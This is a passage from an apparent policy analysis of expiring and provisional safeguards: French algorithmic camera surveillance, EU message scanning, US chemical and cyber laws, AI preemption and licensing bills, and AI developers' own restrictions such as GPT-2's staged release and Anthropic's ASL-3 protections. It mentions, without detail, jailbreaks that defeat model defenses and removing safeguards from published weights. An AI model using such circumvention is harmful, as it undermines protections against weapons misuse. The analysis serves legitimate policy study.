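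*The Impact of Post-Enactment Review on Anti-Terrorism Laws* (Lynch, 2012) examined a wider set of review mechanisms in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, including standing reviewers and special inquiries. They often had only limited success in improving the laws, partly because the institutions were weak. Persistent reviewers can eventually succeed, at least against a power that nobody uses, as they did when the Australian Parliament abolished the detention warrants years after Lynch wrote.

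Renewal votes may also matter by showing a government that support is weakening. By convention, Britain's upper chamber does not vote down orders of this kind, but opponents of control orders forced votes there, losing by 135 to 48 in 2009 and by 57 to 49 in 2010. Control orders were abolished by the end of 2011, though the change of government two months after the second vote is enough to explain that.

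## Time-limited automated surveillance in France and the European Union

France and the European Union have each tried automated monitoring on a temporary legal basis. A French law of 2023 let software watch security-camera footage for signs of danger, and an EU regulation of 2021 let companies scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. Both laws required a formal evaluation, so they show what a review can contribute when someone must collect the evidence. Both passed an expiry date without a renewal in place, the French law in March 2025 and the EU regulation in April 2026.

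### What the French software could detect

French cameras produce far more footage than people can watch. The national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen operators to monitor them, according to the Comité d’évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025), the report of the official evaluation committee. The law of May 19, 2023, on the Paris Olympics allowed software to analyze live images from cameras and drones until March 31, 2025, and to alert an operator when it detected one of eight things:

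- a person or vehicle in a closed area
- movement against the normal direction of traffic
- a crowd that is too dense
- a sudden crowd movement
- an abandoned object
- a firearm
- a fire
- a person on the ground after a fall

The authorities could use the software only at sports, recreational and cultural events with a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, and on nearby streets and public transport. The law banned facial recognition and any other use of biometric data. A later amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, repeats the law's other main limits: the software may not link its results to other personal data, an alert cannot by itself justify a decision about anyone, and people must stay in control of the system.

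Supporters could also argue that the trial brought existing practice under control. Nice, Marseille and other cities had bought such software before 2023, and the Sénat noted that it had been unclear whether transport companies and local authorities were acting legally.

### What the evaluation found

The software detected intrusions, wrong-way movement and crowd density well. Its results were uncertain for crowd movements, uneven for abandoned objects and firearms, and very poor for fires and falls. Density alerts were fairly accurate but helped operators less than intrusion alerts, and the software led to only a handful of interventions. The Comité d'évaluation judged its operational value limited but real. The committee found no harm to civil liberties in the system's design or use at the time, but thought the public was poorly informed.

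The conditions of the trial make these results hard to interpret. The committee was formally set up in June 2024 and had about nine months to work, counting informal meetings from February. It settled its evaluation method on July 25, the day before the opening ceremony. Almost everything it saw came from one supplier, Wintics, because only Cannes, the one town to take part, used the competing product. Most of the statistics came from the police and transport companies that were running the software. They could count false alarms, but counting missed events would have required people to watch all the footage.

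The Olympics were a bad test of the software. So many police, soldiers and volunteers were present that automated alerts added little, and the committee found the software more useful at ordinary events. Operators had only about four months to calibrate it before the Games, and they could not adjust it on site ahead of an event because the law allowed its use only to protect the event itself.

The committee included police and transport officials, but also members of parliament and experts proposed by independent bodies. It declined to say whether France should abandon the software, extend its use or make it permanent, calling this a political choice outside its task. No finding by the committee would have ended the trial early or prevented its renewal.

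### How the trial came to run until 2030

Laurent Nuñez, then head of the Paris police, supported an extension in September 2024, four months before the committee reported. Parliament waited for the report, then in early 2025 amended a transport security bill to extend the trial until December 31, 2027. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension on April 24, more than three weeks after the trial had expired. According to the Conseil d’État, which advises the government on draft laws, the Council did so because the extension was unrelated to the bill. The Council did not object to the surveillance itself, which it had accepted in 2023.

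A procedural mistake therefore left the software without a legal basis for more than eight months. The government tried again with a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. The bill's rapporteur told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that the first trial had been too short to show what the technology could do. He accepted that the new end date fell before the 2030 Games, saying that an experiment should not go on forever. An opponent in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025) replied that the head of the data-protection authority had warned that day of dangers to civil liberties, and that private companies wrote the algorithms without real public control. Parliament revived the trial until the end of 2027.

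Within months the government asked for three more years, in a broad public-order bill called RIPOST. Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues persuaded a committee to delete the extension, arguing in *Amendement n° CL318* that the evaluations had shown the system to be ineffective. The government restored it in July 2026. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues, from the Green group, tried to keep the 2027 date, arguing that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the software worked. Garot, Godard and colleagues proposed the same change for the Socialists. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reported that the Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on August 14. The trial now runs until the end of 2030.

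The government's text, the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026), also extended the surveillance to political events such as international summits, and to buildings and public places that the interior minister lists as particularly exposed, such as tourist sites. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, reports that permits for such places can last three months and be renewed for as long as the threat persists. The group calls this a strategy of small steps and expects near-permanent surveillance, because the authorities had already found a sufficient risk at Taylor Swift concerts and ordinary football matches.

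The government answered that the purposes had not changed and that more varied and frequent use would produce better evidence. The evaluation supports the point about evidence. The committee had found that the software needed time on each camera and was less useful where many police were present, so a few weeks at heavily guarded events could not show whether it was useful more generally. The wider scope came from a Senate review, *Rapport d'information* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), so the government was not simply ignoring the reviewers. The Socialists' claim that the software was plainly ineffective is also too strong for intrusion detection.

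A government that wanted better evidence could have kept the deadline for the second evaluation report, which the Conseil d'État gave as September 30, 2027. Parliament granted the extension more than a year before that date, and the government's amendment moved the report's deadline to 2030 as well. The amendment also kept fire and fall detection, which had performed worst. The first evaluation influenced where the software may operate, but its negative findings had little visible effect. A narrower extension could have tested intrusion detection at a few permanent sites, with an independent count of missed events, and ended unless the results reached a level set in advance.

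The trial has become a model for other proposals. In February 2026 the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, passed the *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l’utilisation par les commerçants d’outils d’analyse* (2026), which would let shops use similar software against theft until the end of 2027, again as an experiment. A committee of both houses kept a similar proposal out of the RIPOST law. La Quadrature du Net reports that many shops already use such software, even though the authorities consider it illegal.

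### Europe's exemption for scanning private messages

Until December 2020, EU rules protecting the confidentiality of communications covered traditional phone and text services but not internet messaging or webmail, which several American companies scanned for child abuse material. A change in telecommunications law then extended the rules to internet messaging and webmail. Facebook stopped scanning messages in Europe, and reports of suspected abuse linked to the EU fell by more than half within months.

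From August 2021 to August 3, 2024, Regulation 2021/1232 restored a legal basis for companies to scan messages, but not voice calls. Scanning was voluntary. Most scanning compares a digital fingerprint of an image with fingerprints of known abuse images. Companies could also use software that estimates whether a new image shows abuse, or whether an adult is trying to groom a child. They had to assess the privacy risks, provide human oversight and publish yearly figures, including error rates.

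Supporters of scanning point out that abuse images keep circulating for years after the crime, that fingerprint matching reveals nothing about innocent messages, and that a company's report is sometimes the only lead police get to a child who is still being abused. The fall in reports after December 2020 shows that scanning finds a great deal of suspected material, but not how many children went without help, because a report may concern an old image, a duplicate or something legal. Critics object that companies search the messages of people nobody suspects, and that determined offenders can move to encrypted services. In 2024, nearly half the reports that Germany's federal police received from the American clearinghouse did not concern a crime under German law, although many of those reports came from sources other than private messages.

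Error rates have to be very low when almost everything scanned is innocent. Suppose software scans a billion messages, and 10,000 of them contain abuse material. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one innocent message in 10,000, it produces 9,000 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones. Fingerprint matching produces far fewer false alerts than software that classifies new images or conversations, so a useful evaluation would have to report each method separately.

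### What the Commission could measure

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had to report on the exemption by August 2023. It published the report on December 19, nearly three weeks after asking for a two-year extension.

The Commission's report was late, but it would not have settled much even on time. The Commission concluded that the data were insufficient for a definitive judgment on whether the scanning was proportionate. Companies counted different things in different ways, and some did not separate European users from others or give comparable error rates. Many governments supplied incomplete figures on convictions and on children identified, so the Commission could not trace what resulted from the companies' reports.

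Lawmakers extended the exemption anyway, to April 3, 2026, and required the companies to report their figures in a standard form. The review thus improved data collection but did not affect the decision to extend. A second report, in late 2025, again left the central question unanswered, and in December the Commission proposed extending the exemption for another two years.

The two-period example assumed that everyone learns the truth after the first period. If lawmakers renew a measure after every inconclusive review, the chance of rollback, r, cannot be higher than the chance that the review is conclusive. The measure with L = 15 needed r above 2/3, so a review with an even chance of a clear answer is not enough, even if lawmakers always act on bad news. The reverse rule, ending the measure after every inconclusive review, raises q and would stop useful scanning because governments kept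 poor records.

Permission must therefore depend on good data from the start. For example, a company could lose the right to use a detection method if it failed to publish that method's error rate. This would not work for the figures on victims and convictions, which only governments hold, because companies and children would suffer if a ministry failed to report them.

### The lapse of April 2026

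The exemption was supposed to last only until the EU agreed on a permanent law, which the Commission proposed in May 2022. The proposal went much further than the exemption, since it would have let authorities order companies to scan, including on encrypted services. In November 2023 the European Parliament said scanning should require a judge's order aimed at particular suspects or groups, and that encrypted messages should be exempt. The national governments, which decide jointly with Parliament, could not agree on a position until November 2025, when they dropped compulsory scanning and proposed making the exemption for voluntary scanning permanent.

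Because of this delay, there was no permanent law to replace the exemption in 2024, and Parliament agreed to a shorter extension than the Commission had wanted. By early 2026, Parliament and the governments had only begun to negotiate the permanent law. In March, Parliament was willing to extend the exemption to August 2027, but with limits close to those it wanted in the permanent law. The governments did not accept them, talks failed, and on March 26 Parliament voted down the extension. The exemption expired on April 3.

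Unlike Section 702, the temporary EU rules that allowed companies to scan private messages had no continuation clause. After they lapsed, companies could still check public posts and act on complaints from users, but scanning private messages again lacked a clear legal basis in privacy law. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap criticized the lapse in a joint statement and said they would continue their voluntary efforts. A legal expiry may change little if companies keep their scanning software running and regulators hesitate to act against them.

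Weak evidence gave Parliament grounds to demand limits, but it had accepted similarly weak evidence in 2024. By 2026 the governments had agreed on a permanent version of the same scanning, so another extension without changes would have given them most of what they wanted while the talks continued. A majority in Parliament could prevent that by refusing to renew, much as the Canadian opposition had done in 2007. People who consider the scanning disproportionate can conclude that the expiry date worked, while those who think it protects children can regard the lapse as premature. Five years of reporting had not produced the figures needed to determine who was right.

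## Protective laws that expire, from chemical security to AI bills

Opponents of scanning private messages had reason to welcome its lapse in April 2026, but two American security laws expired even though hardly anyone in Congress wanted them to. One made chemical plants guard against terrorists, and the other protected companies that share information about cyberattacks. Both worked mainly by changing what private companies did, as most AI safety rules would, so their expiry suggests how an AI safeguard might end while people still need it.

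### The end of chemical plant inspections

From 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards program (CFATS) required companies to tell the government if they held more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals. Officials screened more than 40,000 facilities and classed 3,200 as high-risk. Each high-risk facility had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, covering matters such as fences, staff checks and incident reports, and inspectors checked whether it followed the plan. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) explains that the government set the standards but let each company choose how to meet them.

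The program's legal authority expired on July 28, 2023. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the program, told companies in its *CFATS Announcement* (2023) that they no longer had to report their chemicals or carry out their security plans. The agency stopped inspections and closed the website through which companies had checked employees against the federal terrorist watchlist. It still offered free assessments, but only to companies that asked.

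In *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*, Murray (2023), the official in charge of the agency's chemical security work, estimated the effects of the lapse after four months. Inspectors had been visiting about 160 sites a month and finding security gaps at more than a third of them, so they had missed about 640 inspections and would probably have found gaps at more than 200 of those sites. The agency had been vetting 9,000 names a month, so companies had decided on access for about 36,000 people without a watchlist check. The law firm Williams Mullen later put that number at around 45,000. Murray also estimated that at least 200 more facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals that needed better protection.

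These figures measure lost activity rather than harm, and they come from an agency that wanted its program back. Murray's strongest claim was that the agency would probably have identified a known or suspected terrorist during those four months. The vetting began in December 2015 and turned up "more than 10" people with possible ties to terrorism. Ten cases spread evenly over those seven and a half years average about 0.44 every four months, which gives a 36% chance of at least one. The chance would be higher if most of the cases came after 2019, when the agency extended vetting to many more sites. Still, "possible" seems fairer than "likely". Attacks on chemical plants are so rare that several years without one would be weak evidence that the inspections had been unnecessary.

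### Why a 409–1 vote was not enough

The House voted 409–1 to extend the program for two years. In the Senate, supporters asked on July 26 to take up the bill by unanimous consent, which lets any one senator object, and Rand Paul did. Senate leaders can overcome an objection with 60 votes, but the procedure takes several days, and the Senate was about to leave for its summer recess. In Gersen's theory, an expiry date shifts the work of passing a law onto those who want renewal. Here, they ran out of time on the Senate floor even though they probably had enough votes there.

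This kind of failure is most likely for small, uncontroversial programs. Senate leaders are less likely to set aside a week for chemical plant inspections than for a major surveillance law, and even a week wasn't enough for the surveillance law in 2026.

Paul argued that the program burdened business, kept new companies out of the industry and duplicated other agencies' work. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had compared CFATS with eight other chemical security programs and found that six had some requirements that duplicated it for certain facilities. It also found possible gaps, because the law exempted some facilities from CFATS. Congress could have used the deadline to remove the duplication and close the gaps, but the program lapsed, which ended the useful requirements along with the redundant ones.

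Many of the regulated companies wanted the rules back. Chemistry World's *Six month gap in vetting people with access to high-risk chemicals* (2024) reported that industry leaders were renewing their calls for the program six months after it expired. One reason, according to Murray, was that stable rules had let companies plan their security budgets years ahead. But Congress had still not restored the program by July 2025, two years after it lapsed.

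Restoring it also gets harder with time. The Congressional Research Service warned that the agency might cut or reassign its chemical security staff, and that companies might lose expertise too. The agency no longer has accurate information on where the dangerous chemicals are. Option value therefore matters when ending a safeguard as well as when adopting one, because a government that ends a safeguard to keep its options open may lose the inspectors it would need to restore it.

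Companies could drop their security plans the day the chemical rules expired, whereas after the Section 702 surveillance power expired, existing orders required companies to keep cooperating for up to nine months. There is no obvious reason why the more intrusive program should have been phased out more gradually.

### The law on sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to pass on signs of an attack, such as the address of a server that hackers are using. It protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share this information with the government or each other, and it exempts the information from public disclosure laws. Privacy advocates feared that personal data would reach intelligence agencies this way. Concern about the act's powers led Congress to make it expire after ten years, according to Lawfare (2025).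 As a further hedge, the act required inspectors general to report on it every two years.

The trial ended on September 30, 2025, along with the government's annual funding. The law lapsed from October 1 to November 12, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Congress then extended it to the end of September. DiMolfetta reported a further extension to December 11 in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

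Paul was again the main obstacle, now as chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee. He wanted any long-term renewal to bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint was partly about the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares the initials CISA with the 2015 law. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of conflating the two, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Companies lost legal protection because of this separate dispute, although Paul's concern about official pressure on speech is legitimate for Congress to debate and is itself about concentrated power.

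The law otherwise had wide support. The House homeland security committee had unanimously approved a renewal to 2035, and the Trump administration's cyber officials wanted a renewal without conditions. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that 35 industry groups had asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill. Only the House version includes one. Paul will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take the Senate in January, but the law is due to expire again before then.

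Short extensions increase the risk of a lapse because each creates another deadline. If Congress has a 10% chance of missing any given deadline, a ten-year renewal carries a 10% risk of a lapse, while the four deadlines this law has had in fifteen months carry a 34% risk of at least one. Congress missed two of the first three.

### How much sharing fell

There is little sign that sharing stopped, although experts warned before the first lapse that it would. The Department of Homeland Security said it would keep its sharing platform running during a lapse, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025). Threat Beat's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026) noted that some companies said they would keep sharing while others declined to say. Michael Daniel, who heads a group of companies that exchange such information, told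 Roll Call a year after the original expiry that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations that weren't yet sharing, but that would be hard for him to observe because his members had already decided to take part.

The law's protections also continue to cover what companies shared while it was in force, so a lapse leaves only new sharing unprotected. This continuation clause is well designed because companies do not suffer for having relied on the law, while Congress still has a reason to act.

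The government's sharing system had larger problems than the expiry date. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), published four days before the first lapse, tracked the system's use over several years.

| Year | Threat indicators and defenses shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
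| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The number of participants fell by 65% while the legal protections were fully in force. The inspector general blamed the agency for not recruiting enough participants. The volume of sharing depended on a few large contributors, collapsing in 2022 when one federal agency stopped taking part and recovering in 2024 mostly because of a single company. We could therefore learn little about the effect of the lapse by comparing indicator counts before and after October 2025, since one company joining or leaving could outweigh everything else.

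The report also found that the agency had no approved plan for the system if the law expired. The system cost about $1 million a month. Agencies that depend on a temporary law need a plan for its expiration, and this agency had known the date for ten years.

An arrangement with no expiry date can fail too. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security abolished an advisory council where companies and officials had discussed security weaknesses in private. Oil and gas companies then refused to share the findings of a cyber working group and canceled a meeting because they no longer knew what they could safely disclose. According to Threat Beat, the promised replacement had not appeared almost a year later. This is a clearer case of lost information sharing than either lapse of the 2015 law, and a later expiry date for that law would not have prevented it.

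The deadlines also didn't bring the law up to date. It was written before generative AI, and Daniel wants it to cover newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. He favors a medium-length renewal to give Congress time to revise it. Fourteen months of short extensions have kept the 2015 text in force without giving Congress that time.

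### Federal laws that override state AI laws

Much of America's AI law comes from the states, which had one AI law in 2016 and 131 in 2024, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026). Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call this preemption. It removes safeguards already in force and moves decisions about new ones to the federal government, so it can both increase misuse or misalignment risk and centralize authority.

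AI companies have a reasonable argument for preemption. A developer usually trains a model once for the whole country, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. Fifty different sets of rules would also be expensive to follow. The main question is what Congress would replace the state laws with, and whether it would keep that replacement working.

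In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws that regulate AI for ten years, without offering comparable federal protections. Senators first rewrote the moratorium as a condition for federal broadband money. A later compromise would have cut it to five years and exempted some laws, including ones that protect children, but the deal collapsed within days. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Halving its length had not won over its critics, which is weak evidence against Berman's worry that an expiry date makes an overbroad measure easier to pass.

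A year later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not state laws on how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. It would also "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, though state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards.

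In exchange, this draft would have required developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling and stop states from responding to new harms. The draft also would have extended the cyber-sharing law to 2035, so it treated preemption as the more doubtful measure.

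The three-year limit is better than ten years, but its expiry would not undo all the effects of preemption. A state law that Congress has preempted usually stays on the books, and the state can enforce it again once the preemption ends. But by then the state may have lost the staff who enforced it, and its legislature would have gone three years without writing rules for newer models. AI companies would also have a strong reason to lobby for an extension before the limit expired.

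Preemption also makes a premature lapse more dangerous, because it removes state laws that could serve as a backup. Suppose a federal safeguard has a 20% chance of failing or lapsing in some period, and an equivalent state safeguard has the same chance independently. People would lose all protection 4% of the time with both laws in place, and 20% of the time if Congress preempted the state law. The real gap would be smaller, because the risks are not independent and state laws cover less, though preemption would still increase the risk. If Congress wants to replace state safeguards, the preemption should end no later than the federal duties that justify it. Otherwise a missed deadline could leave companies with no federal rules while states were still forbidden to write their own.

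Support for preemption has since weakened. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. It would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By December Trahan had a revised version, and there were two stronger proposals, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. None of the three would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford called this a remarkable shift in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

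### Testing programs and licenses with an end date

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, has the clearest expiry date of any AI safeguard in Congress. It would set up a program at the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control and use as weapons. Developers would have to take part in the program to release an advanced system. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Well before that, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based partly on the test results.

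Combining an early report with a late expiry date is sensible because Congress would have years to act on what it learned. But if Congress failed to renew the program in time, as happened with chemical security, the tests would stop at once, possibly when AI systems were far more dangerous than at the start. The secretary would also be reporting on a program that the same department runs, which is a poor way to find out whether it has too much power.

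Each of the three proposals of late 2026 would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest and would require approval before release. These powers could reduce misuse and misalignment, but they would also let one department decide which companies may sell advanced AI, so there is a good case for making them temporary. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January must start again in the new Congress, which leaves time to work out how these powers should end.

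A sunset clause's time limit should start when the law's measures take effect. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to begin, so if a three-year limit started at enactment, half of it would pass before anyone could see how those measures worked.

Someone could also do lasting harm during a short lapse. The three-day lapse of the cyber-sharing law seems to have done little harm, because companies could delay sharing or take a small legal risk. Three days without a licensing rule could matter much more, because a developer could publish a model's weights in that time and no later renewal would bring them back. A licensing law needs a continuation clause that keeps the approval requirement in force for a fixed period, perhaps six months, after Congress misses the renewal deadline. The regulator could lose other powers immediately, such as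 the power to begin new investigations, so that it would still have a reason to want Congress to decide.

### Safeguards postponed before they begin

Lawmakers can also remove a safeguard temporarily by postponing it before it takes effect. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit, to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Most of these requirements were set to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

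The main reason was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. The European Commission first proposed starting the duties once those standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. That was probably wise, since companies help write the standards, and those that wanted more time would have gained from further delay.

In the meantime, people denied a job or a loan by a faulty system lose protection, and lawmakers have less evidence to work with. The act as passed in 2024 required a full evaluation by August 2029. That evaluation would have covered three years of experience with most high-risk duties on the original schedule, but would cover only 20 months on the new one. A fixed date also doesn't prevent a second postponement.

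American agencies can cause the same delay without any vote. A 2022 law required the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to write rules that make important companies report cyberattacks. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline, and Bureaucracy Times reported in November 2026 that the rules had been under White House review since October 1. The voluntary sharing law was meant to work alongside this mandatory system, which still does not exist.

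### The case for expiry dates in AI law

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues for expiry dates because he has the opposite worry, that bad AI rules will last too long. His *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, published by the Harvard JOLT Digest, gives the example of a US rule that makes truckers place warning triangles on the road behind a stopped truck. A driverless truck may need to carry a person just to do this. Frazier argues that fewer such rules would outlast the conditions they were written for if laws expired unless legislators renewed them. But this example is awkward, and an amendment would fit it better, because the rule still makes sense for trucks with drivers and letting it expire would end the requirement for them too.

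Frazier accepts that expiry dates often disappoint. Legislators may use the promise of a later review to win votes for a bill and then make it permanent after a poor evaluation. Companies may not know whether to invest in complying with a law that could soon end. To improve evaluation, he proposes that lawmakers set criteria in advance and that university researchers assess the law independently before the vote on renewal. He would also add "sunrise" clauses, which delay a law until the regulator has the staff to enforce it. Where an expiry date is politically impossible, he wants at least a regular review.

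Frazier's evidence suggests that reviews alone are unreliable. Nine federal agencies analyzed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. But a study of reviews by 22 agencies under President Obama found that the agencies revised, clarified or removed text 90% of the time. Frazier concludes that much depends on the administration. If so, a review clause is a weak check on an administration that wants to keep the power under review.

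The two lapses support his warning about uncertainty. Chemical companies wanted stable rules so they could budget, and Daniel thought the unsettled status of the cyber law kept newcomers away. But better evaluation would probably not have saved either law. The GAO had identified the duplication in chemical security more than two years before the deadline, and inspectors general had reported on cyber sharing throughout its ten years. Nearly everyone who voted on the chemical program wanted to keep it, but the Senate could not get a renewal past one member in the time available.

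Frazier mentions the relevant design choice, the voting threshold for renewal, only in passing. Congress could guarantee a simple-majority vote on renewing a safeguard before it expires, as it has guaranteed such votes on trade agreements. Under that rule both laws would very likely have survived. Members would need to be able to offer amendments. Otherwise they would have to choose between renewing flawed provisions and losing them, as Canadian members did in 2007. Limiting amendments to those about the program itself would have let Paul try to remove duplicated chemical rules but kept out unrelated demands.

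A guaranteed majority vote would also make it easier to renew a harmful power. In the two-period example, it lowers q, the chance of losing a useful measure, but it can also lower r, the chance of ending a bad one. That tradeoff looks worthwhile for plant inspections, where renewing a poor program mainly wastes money and effort. It is much less attractive for a power to decide who may release an AI model, because a government that misused the power might well have the majority needed to renew it.

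## Provisional access restrictions set by AI developers

AI companies can restrict their own models without waiting for Congress. A company that runs a model on its own servers decides who may use it and can change that decision within hours, as Anthropic did when it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the day of the June order. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, and users can train the safeguards away. A company that starts with restricted access can still loosen the restrictions later.

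*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) compared withholding a dangerous model to the way security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the affected company has a fix. During the delay, people who would have used the model for defense lose time they can't get back. After the June order, more than a hundred cyber and technology executives complained to the government that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Even a restriction that is easy to lift may stay in place if the company has no reason to lift it.

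### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version about a twelfth that size. OpenAI worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. The evidence at that point was mostly samples of the model's writing, some of which could pass for a person's. OpenAI promised to discuss the policy publicly again in six months.

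OpenAI published a larger version in May and one about half the full size in August, along with the promised report. By then outside researchers were testing how credible readers found the text, and OpenAI knew that several other groups were building similar models. Days later, two researchers from Brown University published their replica of the full model. OpenAI released its own full model in November. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector still missed about one in twenty of the full model's texts.

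The restriction ended within nine months and the review came on time, unlike with most of the laws in the earlier sections. But the evidence was weaker than the orderly schedule suggests, because a lack of misuse of the small versions was a poor guide to how people would use the full one. Each release was also permanent, so OpenAI could halt further releases but not withdraw earlier ones. After the Brown replica, OpenAI was largely deciding whether to publish something that others already had.

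### Anthropic's provisional safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in 2023, set stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards were for models that could significantly help someone with a basic science education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 was clearly better than its predecessor at related test tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, so it applied the safeguards and kept testing. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quoted the company calling this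 a "precautionary and provisional action".

Some of the safeguards were meant to stop users from getting dangerous help. Classifiers scanned requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of content, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic paid outsiders to report "universal" jailbreaks, which reliably defeat a model's defenses, and let vetted organizations apply for exemptions from some of the blocking. More than 100 new security controls protected the model's weights from theft. One limited how fast data could leave the computers that stored the weights. Another required a second person to approve any employee's access to them, and each approval expired automatically. Anthropic acknowledged in its standard that a model with published weights might never pass the required tests, because users could probably remove its safeguards.

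Anthropic also said it might return to the milder ASL-2 protections if it found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It set no deadline for this decision and gave no outsider a say in it.

Nine months later the safeguards were still in place. Anthropic (2026) said in February that its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next major model reported that it was still hard to be confident about the threshold, and the company applied protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

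This exit condition was unlikely to be met. Anthropic had turned the safeguards on because it couldn't rule out the danger, and it would turn them off only if it could rule the danger out, which becomes harder as models improve. In terms of the two-period example, r was close to zero from the start. That matters less than it would for a surveillance power, because L is also small. The classifiers use some computing power and sometimes block a legitimate biologist. Anthropic bears much of this burden itself, which gives it a reason to drop useless safeguards, but also useful ones that are burdensome.

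### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to temporarily pause training more powerful models if their capabilities grew faster than it could put the necessary safeguards in place. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, no longer contained this commitment.

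Anthropic blamed a combination of three problems: uncertainty about what its models could do had weakened its case for action by the whole industry, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards that stronger models would need might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a RAND report that described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. The company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

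The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company sets itself nonbinding public goals and grades its own progress. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports under certain conditions, which none of Anthropic's models met when the policy came out.

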